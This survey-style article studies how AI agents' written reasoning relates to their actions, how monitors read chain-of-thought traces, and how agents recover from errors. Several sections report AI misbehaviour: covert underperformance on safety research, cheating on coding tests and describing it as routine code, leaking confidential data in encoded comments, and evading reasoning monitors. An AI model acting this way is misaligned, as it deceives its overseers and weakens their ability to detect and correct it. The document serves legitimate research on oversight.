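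Without thoughts, Qwen3-8B's main problem was failing to apply the rule about locked files to information already in its context. Of its 112 violations on log files, 106 involved a file that the record showed as locked, with no flip since, so most did not come from losing count of the flips. It also checked locks nearly twice as often as it did with reasoning on.

The experiment covers only two models, both from one developer, and the whole history fits easily into the context, so old thoughts could preserve little that would otherwise be lost. The effect of thoughts may also depend on model size. Mouseli and Moayedi tested five Qwen3 models and found that thoughts reduced violations in all of them, but by 11.5 points in the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model made fewer mistakes without thoughts, and a leading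 model of 2026 might make hardly any on a task this simple.

### When old thoughts help and when they mislead

Keeping old thoughts helped more in longer runs. With sixteen turns and seven flips, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model was already writing a new thought every turn.

Earlier thoughts also helped a model that was not currently reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model from runs with reasoning and had the model choose the next command without writing a new thought. With only the old commands in the context, Qwen3-8B broke the rule about five times per 100 decisions, and Qwen3.5-9B about ten. With the earlier thoughts restored, both broke it about once per 100. Part of the improvement came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files with the restored thoughts, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh.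 Qwen's standard format deletes earlier thoughts, while MiniMax trains its M2 model to carry them forward.

A note can become wrong when a later event changes the state it recorded. To measure this, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 points per model at which an earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked. They then asked for the next command twice, once with no further event and once after an announced flip locked the file. An ideal agent would often move the file in the first version and never in the second.

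| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No new thought, no notes | 10 → 10 | 32 → 20 |
| No new thought, notes kept | 36 → 31 | 33 → 17 |
| New thought, no notes | 36 → 19 | 46 → 13 |
| New thought, notes kept | 52 → 21 | 40 → 1 |

*Times out of 75 that the agent moved the file: without the flip → with the flip.*

Without a new thought, Qwen3-8B made 31 wrong moves after a flip when it had the notes, compared with 10 when it didn't. It kept acting on the note despite the flip. A new thought made both models respond to the event, though Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file 21 times.

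In all 21 of those cases, the same file had flipped at least once before. In eleven, the model wrote that the lock had flipped "again" and still concluded that the file was unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, without giving any lock values. In a new run of the test, the labels cut the number of wrong moves from 26 to 13, but had no clear effect on the agent that wrote no thought. This would be expected if the model counts the flips in its thought, because clearer announcements can only help a model that counts them.

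### What the thought has to contain

A thought might help only by giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it acts. Verma and colleagues could not rule this out with placebo thoughts, because they changed the worked examples that the model imitated. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the thought that came immediately before the command, in 400 saved situations per model.

| Text in place of the thought | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
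|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 40 |
| As many dots as the real thought had tokens | 47 | 40 |
| A thought from a different run | 82 | 40 |
| A correct table of all locks and locations | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own thought | 6 | 4 |

*Per cent of attempts that broke the rule. The situations come from later turns, so the rates are not comparable with those for whole runs.*

Each percentage is based on 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own thought is too large to be due to chance. Dots gave no benefit, so the content of the thought matters.

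More surprisingly, the model still often moved files that the table listed as locked, even though the table contained everything it needed to know about the locks. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked files 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. A useful thought apparently includes both the facts and which command they permit.

Mouseli and Moayedi then tested whether the model's action follows the thought or the history. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, had the model write a thought for each, and then swapped the thoughts. With the thought written for the same history, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file and moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs. Given the thought written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, although the first observation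 in its context still listed the file as locked. When the thought was held fixed, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

Exchanging the thoughts also worked on Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had flipped in the meantime, but not on Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B's own thoughts had made it avoid the locked file but had not led it to move the unlocked one, so exchanging them changed little.

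A subtler edit had almost no effect. Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the words for the file's lock status in the model's finished thought, from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. Across both models, only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. One edited thought described alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the instruction not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. Once the thought contained a plan, the command followed it, and the facts behind the plan hardly mattered. A reader who finds a false statement in such a thought therefore can't assume that it caused the action.

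### Redirecting an agent through its thoughts

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a different model and task in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step, it sees the complete grid and chooses one of four directions. The researchers gave it the situation from one decision with the beginning of its reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different direction, and made it answer immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the inserted reasoning, and at most 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the situation shown.

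Adding one sentence to an agent's reasoning often changed the move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning, inserted a statement that the agent's second choice was correct, and made the agent answer immediately. If the agent had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would eventually make, its preference always switched to the suggested one. At 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move less than 10% of the time. The switching rates probably overstate how easily a stray false sentence would divert a normal run, because the agent had no chance to notice that the inserted sentence was wrong.

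Deleting part of a model's reasoning can give a different impression of its influence on the next action than replacing it does. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), researchers cut passages from the reasoning of models playing a board game and had the models choose again. They concluded that the reasoning drives the choice of move, but when they cut only the final paragraphs, in which the model confirmed its choice, the move changed in at most 2.1% of turns. This is compatible with the file-lock results, because a model can reach the same conclusion again if its analysis of the moves is still there, whereas a borrowed thought supplies a different conclusion.

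Yao and colleagues had already used this influence to correct an agent in 2022. Their interleaved agent failed an ALFWorld game after it wrote a thought that included a false sentence. A person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, and the agent then completed the task. The person only had to edit two thoughts instead of typing dozens of commands. The researchers argue that an acting-only agent is harder to correct this way, because changing a few of its actions may not change the rest of its behaviour.

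It is a single demonstration, and they left a systematic study to future work. The hints also gave the agent new information, which might have worked just as well in an ordinary user message. The later experiments make the method more credible and suggest that a person who corrects a fact should also correct the plan the agent based on it.

### From reasoning to decision, and from decision to action

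A thought usually contains both reasons and a decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked separately whether an agent's decision followed from its reasons and whether its action matched its decision. The setting was Texas Hold'em poker, with language models in every seat. Poker suits this purpose because a program can estimate the right move from two numbers. Equity is the player's estimated share of the pot, roughly the chance of winning it. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

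pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If a player has to pay 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Wang's rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet). The rule is cruder than good poker, but it provides a fixed reference for every decision.

When the agents had to write their decision on a separate, labelled line, they almost always made the move they had written. The decision and the move differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

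Wang also tried to find the decision without that line, using a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself 26.4% of the time, but most of those contradictions were the program's reading errors. Players often mention a move only to reject it, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program took the rejected move as the decision. Any study that infers an agent's intentions from its prose could make the same mistake.

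But this agreement doesn't show that the earlier reasoning influenced the move, because the agent names the move and then repeats it a few tokens later. Wang tested this influence by having the agents also write down their equity, their pot odds and the rule. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, because 0.42 was above the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. The agent chose to call, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength".

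Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the reference in 62.1% of its decisions. Among the errors that Wang could analyse, 38% came from a poor estimate of equity and 29% were close calls. In the other 33% (218 decisions), as in the example, the numbers were reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them. The agent was more cautious than its rule in all but one of these. Faulty arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions, so a general preference for caution must have influenced these decisions alongside the written reasons.

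Wang attributes these errors to hedging language that overrode the rule. With a new prompt to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the agent made such errors in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. But in the example Wang prints, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision, so it can't have caused it. The agent may have written the remark to explain a choice it had already made for other reasons.

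Models also differ in how often they misapply the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, misapplied the rule in only 8% of its analysable errors, and its main problem was estimating equity. This analysis covers only the 62% of its responses that contained all the labelled lines.

### Mismatches in software agents

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examines 120 trajectories in which three agents tried to repair real software, a more realistic task than locks, grids or card games. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled by hand whether each action fitted the thought before it.

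| Agent | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| OpenHands | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0 | 4.8 |

*Per cent of actions that did not fit the preceding thought.*

Mismatches were rare, as in poker, but more common in failed runs. One of RepairAgent's ten successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. The failed runs were almost twice as long and so had more opportunities for a mismatch, which means this comparison overstates the difference.

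In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix for a bug in a compression library and set out to refine it, but then submitted an empty fix. The correct repair was available at the sixth step, but this confusion kept the agent working until the 38th.

Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that their study shows only correlation. A mismatch between thought and action may cause a run to fail, as it seems to have done here, or a difficult bug may cause both the mismatch and the failure. The agents also ran on older models, including GPT-3.5 for RepairAgent. Thoughts and actions would also match if the thought merely described an action that the model was going to take anyway. The study therefore confirms that agents in realistic work usually do what they have just written, but only the experiments that alter thoughts can show that the writing affects the action.

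### A thought can drive the action and still be incomplete

Even if a written thought determines the next action, it may not show what led the model to that thought. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool before they write any reasoning. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict that choice before the model had written a single token. In every test, when the probe compared a random case that ended in a tool call with a random case that didn't, it ranked the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time.

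A probe might be able to predict whether a model will use a tool even if the model has not yet decided. Some requests clearly need a tool and others clearly don't, and the probe may only detect which kind of request it is. In the file-lock experiment, a classifier that counted words in the visible text recovered the state of the locks about as well as a probe did.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the activations. They took the average activation μ₊ before runs that ended in a tool call and the average μ₋ before runs that did not, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations h:

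v = μ₊ − μ₋,  h′ = h + αv

At the strongest settings, the push reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push, while a push along an unrelated direction reversed none.

In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without a push towards using tools, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one of the two tests, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the push had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, it had invented facts, values or user wishes to justify the call. Someone reading its reasoning in those cases would see the justification but not the push that caused the call.

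The written thought can still affect the action. On the same test, the push towards tools reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned and 29% when it did not. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, so the push most likely shaped the thought, which then shaped the action.

How much of the decision is settled before the model starts writing depends on the task and the model. Okcu and colleagues found that their grid-world agent changed its preferred move six times on average, then settled on one about halfway through its reasoning. When it also announced a choice in words, it had nearly always settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens. In a similar grid world, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicted the next move correctly from activations 41.5% of the time before the reasoning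 and 66.5% after it, so much of the decision was still unsettled when the reasoning began. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, the decision formed only late in the reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues influenced the model artificially, by changing its activations, and a model has no obvious way to report such a change. A fairer test of completeness is to put an influence in the text, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the model mentions it.

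## How much does the record tell an observer about what drove an action?

An observer can usually learn the most from the record of an interleaved run, because it contains both the agent's stated reasons and the results of its tool calls. But the stated reasons can omit something that changed the action. When researchers plant a hint and test whether observers can detect its influence, those who read the reasoning do much better than those who see only the answer, but they still miss many cases. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of a recent flagship model reveals less than its predecessor's, and many users of closed models see only a summary of the reasoning.

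### What each design leaves behind

A reader of a reasoning-only record can check whether each step of the argument follows from the one before, but can't use it to confirm the facts the argument starts from. In the Apple Remote example, the invented claim about Apple TV looked just like a correct one.

The record of an acting-only run consists of tool calls and their results. The surrounding program records these, so they are good evidence of what the agent did and what information it received. Sometimes an observer needs nothing more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, an observer could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. But other actions fit several explanations. If a model does badly on an important test, an observer can't tell from its actions whether it lacked the ability or held back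 on purpose.

An interleaved run records thoughts and observations separately, so a reader can check a claim in a thought against the observations. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that this check can uncover. An agent correctly answered a question with the book series *Animorphs* after writing that a phrase reminded it of *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*, a book in that series. The agent never verified this association, which already presupposed the answer. A test that scores only final answers would count this as a success.

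They propose to measure the problem by the share of reasoning steps that lack support. For a task x and a run τ with L reasoning steps s₁, …, s_L, the share is

U(τ) = (1/L) · Σ 1[Γ(s_l | x, H_l, E_l) < ε]

where H_l stands for the earlier steps and E_l for the evidence available at that point, such as documents and tool outputs. Γ rates the support for a step from 0 to 1, and a step counts against the agent if its rating falls below the threshold ε. In a reasoning-only run, E_l contains nothing from outside, so the measure can test little more than logic. An acting-only run has no steps to rate.

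Yuan and colleagues call a step "unfaithful" if the evidence doesn't support it, but most researchers use the word for a thought that had nothing to do with why the agent acted. The evidence may still fully support such a thought.

### Readability, faithfulness and monitorability

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) separates three properties of a reasoning trace. A trace is readable if a person can follow the text. It is faithful if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to learn something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a test. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) stresses that monitorability depends on the observer as well as the model. The observer is usually a second language model, called a monitor, because agents produce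 far more text than people can read.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. If a model takes its answer from a user's guess and then writes out a derivation, the trace is readable but unfaithful. If someone encodes a complete solution in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, few people can read it, but a reader who decodes it can recover all the reasoning. A trace can also be monitorable without being faithful. If a coding agent decides to return the exact values that the tests expect, and only then writes that it will do so, the statement did not influence the decision, but an observer can still use it to predict the cheating.

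Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Researchers instead test for particular kinds of failure, and Davies and Bearman match each kind to a test.

| Kind of failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification for it | Add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it |
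| The model needs the extra tokens in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or delete parts of the trace and check whether performance falls |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the trace without changing its meaning and check whether performance falls |

The file-lock experiment, which used swapped thoughts and rows of dots, was a test by alteration, which can't show whether a thought mentions everything that shaped it. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report all three tests for every major model. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published some evidence about their models' reasoning, but none reported all three.

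### How a hint test works

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) made the hint test well known. *Learning to Be Monitored* cites both for the finding that biased prompts and hints can change a model's answer without the model mentioning them in its reasoning.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a current version of the test:

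1. They ask the model each question four times without a hint and record how often it answers correctly.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt. In five of their eight tests, the hint is the correct answer, which the prompt presents as the user's guess. In the other three, it is an extra condition that the answer should take into account.
3. A monitor reads the record of each correct answer from the hinted runs and judges whether the model openly relied on the hint.
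4. They compare the share of answers that the monitor flags with the share that the hint must have caused.

The last step matters because the model would have got some of the questions right anyway. If p₀ is the accuracy without the hint and p₁ the accuracy with it, the hint accounts for at least this share of the correct hinted answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the monitor flags a share f of those answers, its score is

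min(f / R, 1)

For example, if a hint raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, R is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A monitor that flags 45% of the correct hinted answers scores 0.45/0.75, or 60%. Wang and colleagues calculate the score for each question and average it over the questions where the hint helped.

They applied the test to Ouro, a family of small looped models. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing more text. Three monitors judged the same runs. One saw only the final answer, one saw only the reasoning, and one saw both.

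| What the monitor sees | Hint is the answer (5 tests) | Hint is a condition (3 tests) | All 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 5.7 | 86.2 | 35.9 |
| Reasoning only | 55.8 | 99.4 | 72.2 |
| Both | 59.6 | 99.8 | 74.7 |

*Average scores in per cent for the model with 2.6 billion parameters, at its standard number of loops.*

The version with 1.4 billion parameters gave similar overall scores of 33.0%, 71.0% and 73.5%. Reading the reasoning about doubled the overall score, and also seeing the final answer added little.

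The benefit depended heavily on the kind of hint. A model that takes an extra condition into account often mentions it in the answer. When a model copies an answer, there is almost no sign of the source, because the correct option looks the same whether the model copied it or worked it out. Acting-only records present a similar difficulty, since a search or command looks the same whatever prompted it.

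These figures probably understate how much an acting-only record reveals. Wang and colleagues left out agent tasks because they were too hard for the looped models, so the monitor without reasoning saw only one final answer. An agent that makes thirty tool calls leaves many more clues. The score also penalises missed cases but not false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get 100%.

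Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the tests to seven open models other than Ouro, with up to 35 billion parameters. Monitors that read the reasoning averaged over 95% for every model when the hint was a condition, but between 48% and 70% when the hint was the answer. Scores also varied by subject. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they were 74% on health questions and 13% on science. The one looped model among the seven had the highest average, so looping does not by itself make reasoning less informative.

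A consideration can also disappear from the final answer while remaining in the reasoning. When the researchers doubled the number of loops in the smaller Ouro model, the score for monitors given only its answers to legal questions fell from 93% to 32%. The score for monitors given the reasoning stayed above 99%.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A hint is a small influence, and a model can use one without writing anything, but it may be unable to carry out a long plan that way. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that on a sufficiently hard task the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation, because the model can't succeed without working through the steps in text. On an easy task, the text may be a justification added after the model had settled on its answer.

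This is the main reply to the hint results. An observer who can't tell that a user's guess nudged the model towards option C might still notice a plan to get around an access restriction, if the model needs to work it out in writing. The reply is stronger for complex misbehaviour than for a slight bias, which may need no written reasoning.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that existing tests do not distinguish between a model that has to write out its reasoning and one that only tends to. The difference matters because further training could remove the tendency without making the model less capable.

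Emmons and colleagues try to measure how much of the necessary reasoning is present. They select hard questions that the model answered correctly, which implies that the reasoning happened somewhere. A second model then grades the trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text, which must be in the same language as the question to get full marks. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A solution in Base64 would score badly on legibility but could get full marks for coverage.

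To check the grader, they deliberately damaged good traces. Scrambling the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting an important step lowered the coverage score. They then graded five reasoning models from 2025 on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of full marks, and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. In some of the lapses, GPT-OSS 120B gave answers that its reasoning never mentioned.

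Traces can earn near-perfect scores like these and still miss many hints. Coverage measures whether a reader could get from the text to the answer, not whether the model got there that way. If a model took its answer from a hint and then wrote a complete and correct derivation, the trace would earn full marks on both scales. The questions also came from benchmarks that ask only for an answer, so there was no action to explain.

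The argument from necessity also applies to fewer tasks as models improve, because they can do more without writing their reasoning down. When OpenAI prevented GPT-6 Astra from reasoning in text, a setting it has no current plans to offer users, the model could still do many more tasks than its predecessors. These included tasks that demand an immediate number, which leave no room to reason in a tool call or in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task the model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

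### Comparing observers on current models

OpenAI compares observers on a wider range of tasks, including agent tasks. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, answers a question about what the tested model did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. Some questions are about whether a change to the input, such as a hint, influenced the result. Others are about which steps the model used to solve a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether its output has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding test.

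The monitor sees the task and either the reasoning, the actions with their results, or everything. Its score combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that a monitor detects, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, and longer reasoning generally helped them. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. A monitor that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, although one that saw only actions did better on Astra.

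Most of the decline came from short traces. Astra more often wrote little or no reasoning, and what it wrote tended to omit the evidence needed for monitoring. In several tests, the gap between the models largely closed when their traces were equally long. Anyone who chooses a low reasoning setting to save money will therefore also have less to inspect.

In two tests, the gap remained even with long traces. In one, a set of health queries called Patient Opinion, the planted information shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning missed evidence in the answers. In the legal questions that Ouro answered, the evidence was in the reasoning instead. An observer therefore does best with access to both the reasoning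 and the final answer.

A model's wording can mislead a monitor even when the relevant fact is in the trace. In coding tasks that could only be passed by cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra more often described the same workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the difference between the two models to where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and acceptable text.

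A model with a higher score isn't always more open. In one task, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures. Monitors caught Astra more often because it hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler places such as image captions.

Other developers report mixed results. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's assessment that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in more powerful models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

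Monitors can miss a model's underperformance outside a test, as they did at OpenAI. In November 2026, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. OpenAI says that in most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors did not flag it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, 2026). According to the system card, OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra covers whole trajectories, including the reasoning.

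The traces did contain a weaker sign of the problem, which was ethical doubt. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, 7.9% of internal traces on safety research expressed an ethical doubt, compared with 2.9% of those on capabilities research. In a controlled test, Astra completed about six percentage points less of the work when OpenAI presented it as safety research. Excluding refusals and traces with an explicit decision to withhold help left a gap of 4.7 points, so an observer who looked only for an announced decision would have missed most of the problem. Excluding every trace with even a brief ethical doubt reduced the gap to 0.75 points. Doubts therefore help to predict the poor work, although this comparison can't show that they caused it.

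### When a trace is informative about the wrong thing

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, explain mathematically why a trace can be informative and still fail to answer the observer's question. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property of the output that interests the observer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Since the observer already has the prompt, what counts is the information that the reasoning adds to it. That information splits into two parts:

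I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is all the information the reasoning gives about the output. The first term on the right is the part about the property in question, and the last term is the part about everything else. From a coding agent's reasoning, an observer might be able to predict a program's algorithm, function names and layout, yet learn nothing about whether the program recognises the tests and returns ready-made answers. The left side would then be large, but the first term on the right would be zero.

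An ideal monitor can gain from the reasoning only as much as the useful term allows. If δ is the increase in its accuracy when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt,

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

This is an upper limit on the increase. An increase of 20 percentage points requires at least 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats of information about the property (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but a trace with that much information may produce a smaller increase or none. The information can also come from an explanation the model writes after reaching its answer, so monitorability doesn't require faithfulness.

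Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. A monitor may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the output, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may correctly predict what the model will do but misclassify whether that counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, because these have little ability to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. OpenAI's coding example fits this, since the reasoning available to the monitor described the workaround, but the monitor often classified it as acceptable.

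The theory applies to properties that an observer could in principle determine from the prompt and the output. The cause of an action isn't always such a property. Two runs can have the same prompt and answer even if a hint led to the answer in only one of them. The theory therefore applies better to the question of whether an agent cheated than to why it acted as it did.

Anwar and colleagues also turn their account into a training method. For one prompt they have the model write 16 traces, then measure how much more probable an output is after its own trace than after the average of the group:

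log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | zₖ, x) over the 16 traces]

Here o is the output, z its own trace and zₖ each trace in the group. The quantity is high when the output depends on what its own trace contains. Adding it to the training reward made traces cover more of the reasoning while remaining legible, and kept the model from concealing its cheating when the reward also included a monitor. In other experiments without this addition, reasoning became less revealing even though nothing in the reward targeted it, so developers can't assume that reasoning will stay informative just because the reward doesn't target it.

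### What users can see

All the results for observers who read the reasoning assume access to the original text, which anyone who runs an open model has. Several developers of closed models show users only a summary. Emmons and colleagues excluded such summaries from their test and so could grade only Google's own models and open ones. Their high scores therefore do not apply to those summaries.

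Davies and Bearman write that developers withhold the raw text because competitors could use it to train their own models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer. They recommend giving access to vetted outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already received raw reasoning from several developers under agreed terms for a pilot study of risks.

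Outside evaluators do not always get to see a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for deception, had a version with visible reasoning for two of its three days of testing, according to OpenAI. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use an older model for one of its comparisons.

Even the raw text may need explaining. When OpenAI published reasoning from a case of agents misbehaving, it printed plain-language interpretations beside the original. Interpretations and summaries make a trace easier to read, but the reader depends on them to convey anything subtle. A summary could easily omit a brief mention of a user's guess or a passing ethical doubt.

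The user of an interleaved agent built on a closed model may therefore see only the tool calls, their results and a condensed account of the reasons, which is not much more than an acting-only agent records. The developer can ask the model to write a short reason before each call, as ReAct did. Readers can compare that reason with the action that follows, but the model may write it after longer reasoning that they never see, so it doesn't replace the hidden reasoning.

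## How does each design notice and recover from an error during a run?

Agents that use tools usually react when a tool reports a failure, but they miss many wrong results that look normal. A reasoning-only system has more trouble noticing errors because it gets no outside information that could show one of its facts is false. Written thoughts help an agent keep track of a long task, but in a 2026 experiment with faulty tools, reasoning models recovered no more often than similar models without reasoning.

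To recover from an error, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, change its approach, and still reach the goal. It can miss the error, as when it reads a wrong price and buys the product, or fail to change its approach, as when it receives an error message and sends the same invalid request again. It can also notice the error and change its approach but run out of steps before it finishes. Recovery here happens within one run, so it doesn't include starting again after a failed attempt or repairing a plan made in advance.

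### How errors add up over a run

If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task, an agent completes a task of n steps with probability

pⁿ

With p = 0.98, it completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. Now suppose that the agent repairs a fraction q of its errors. Its success rate per step rises to

p + (1 − p)q

With q = 0.5 this is 0.99, and the agent completes the 50 steps 61% of the time, as often as if it made half as many errors and repaired none.

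If an agent must notice an error, change course and then succeed in order to repair it, the probability of repair, q, is the product of the probabilities of those three steps. An agent that manages each step 80% of the time repairs about 51% of its errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the first formula to work out how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

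H ≈ ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time can complete a task of about 34 steps half the time. Raising the per-step success rate to 99% doubles that length to about 69 steps, although a gain of one percentage point would look minor on a test of single steps.

These formulas assume that p is constant throughout the run and that an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at the next. They also leave out the extra steps that a repair takes.

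Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a simple task. They gave each model a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The model had all the information it needed and no planning to do. Without reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them.

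Accuracy fell partly because the context got longer and partly because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. At turn 100, they scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more errors it contained, the more often models got the next addition wrong, and larger models were no less affected.

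The independence assumption therefore fails for these models. Because each error makes the next one more likely, pⁿ overestimates success on long runs, and repairing an early error helps more than the formula implies.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting non-reasoning models to write a chain of thought did not have the same effect, so the protection seems to come from training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce correct results instead of continuing the pattern in its context. They also point out that Qwen's format removes reasoning from earlier turns, and that the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

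Other remedies were less general. Deleting all but the latest turns helped, but only because the task was to keep a running total, which doesn't depend on anything older. Telling the model to check its previous total before each addition helped one family of models until the checks filled the context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

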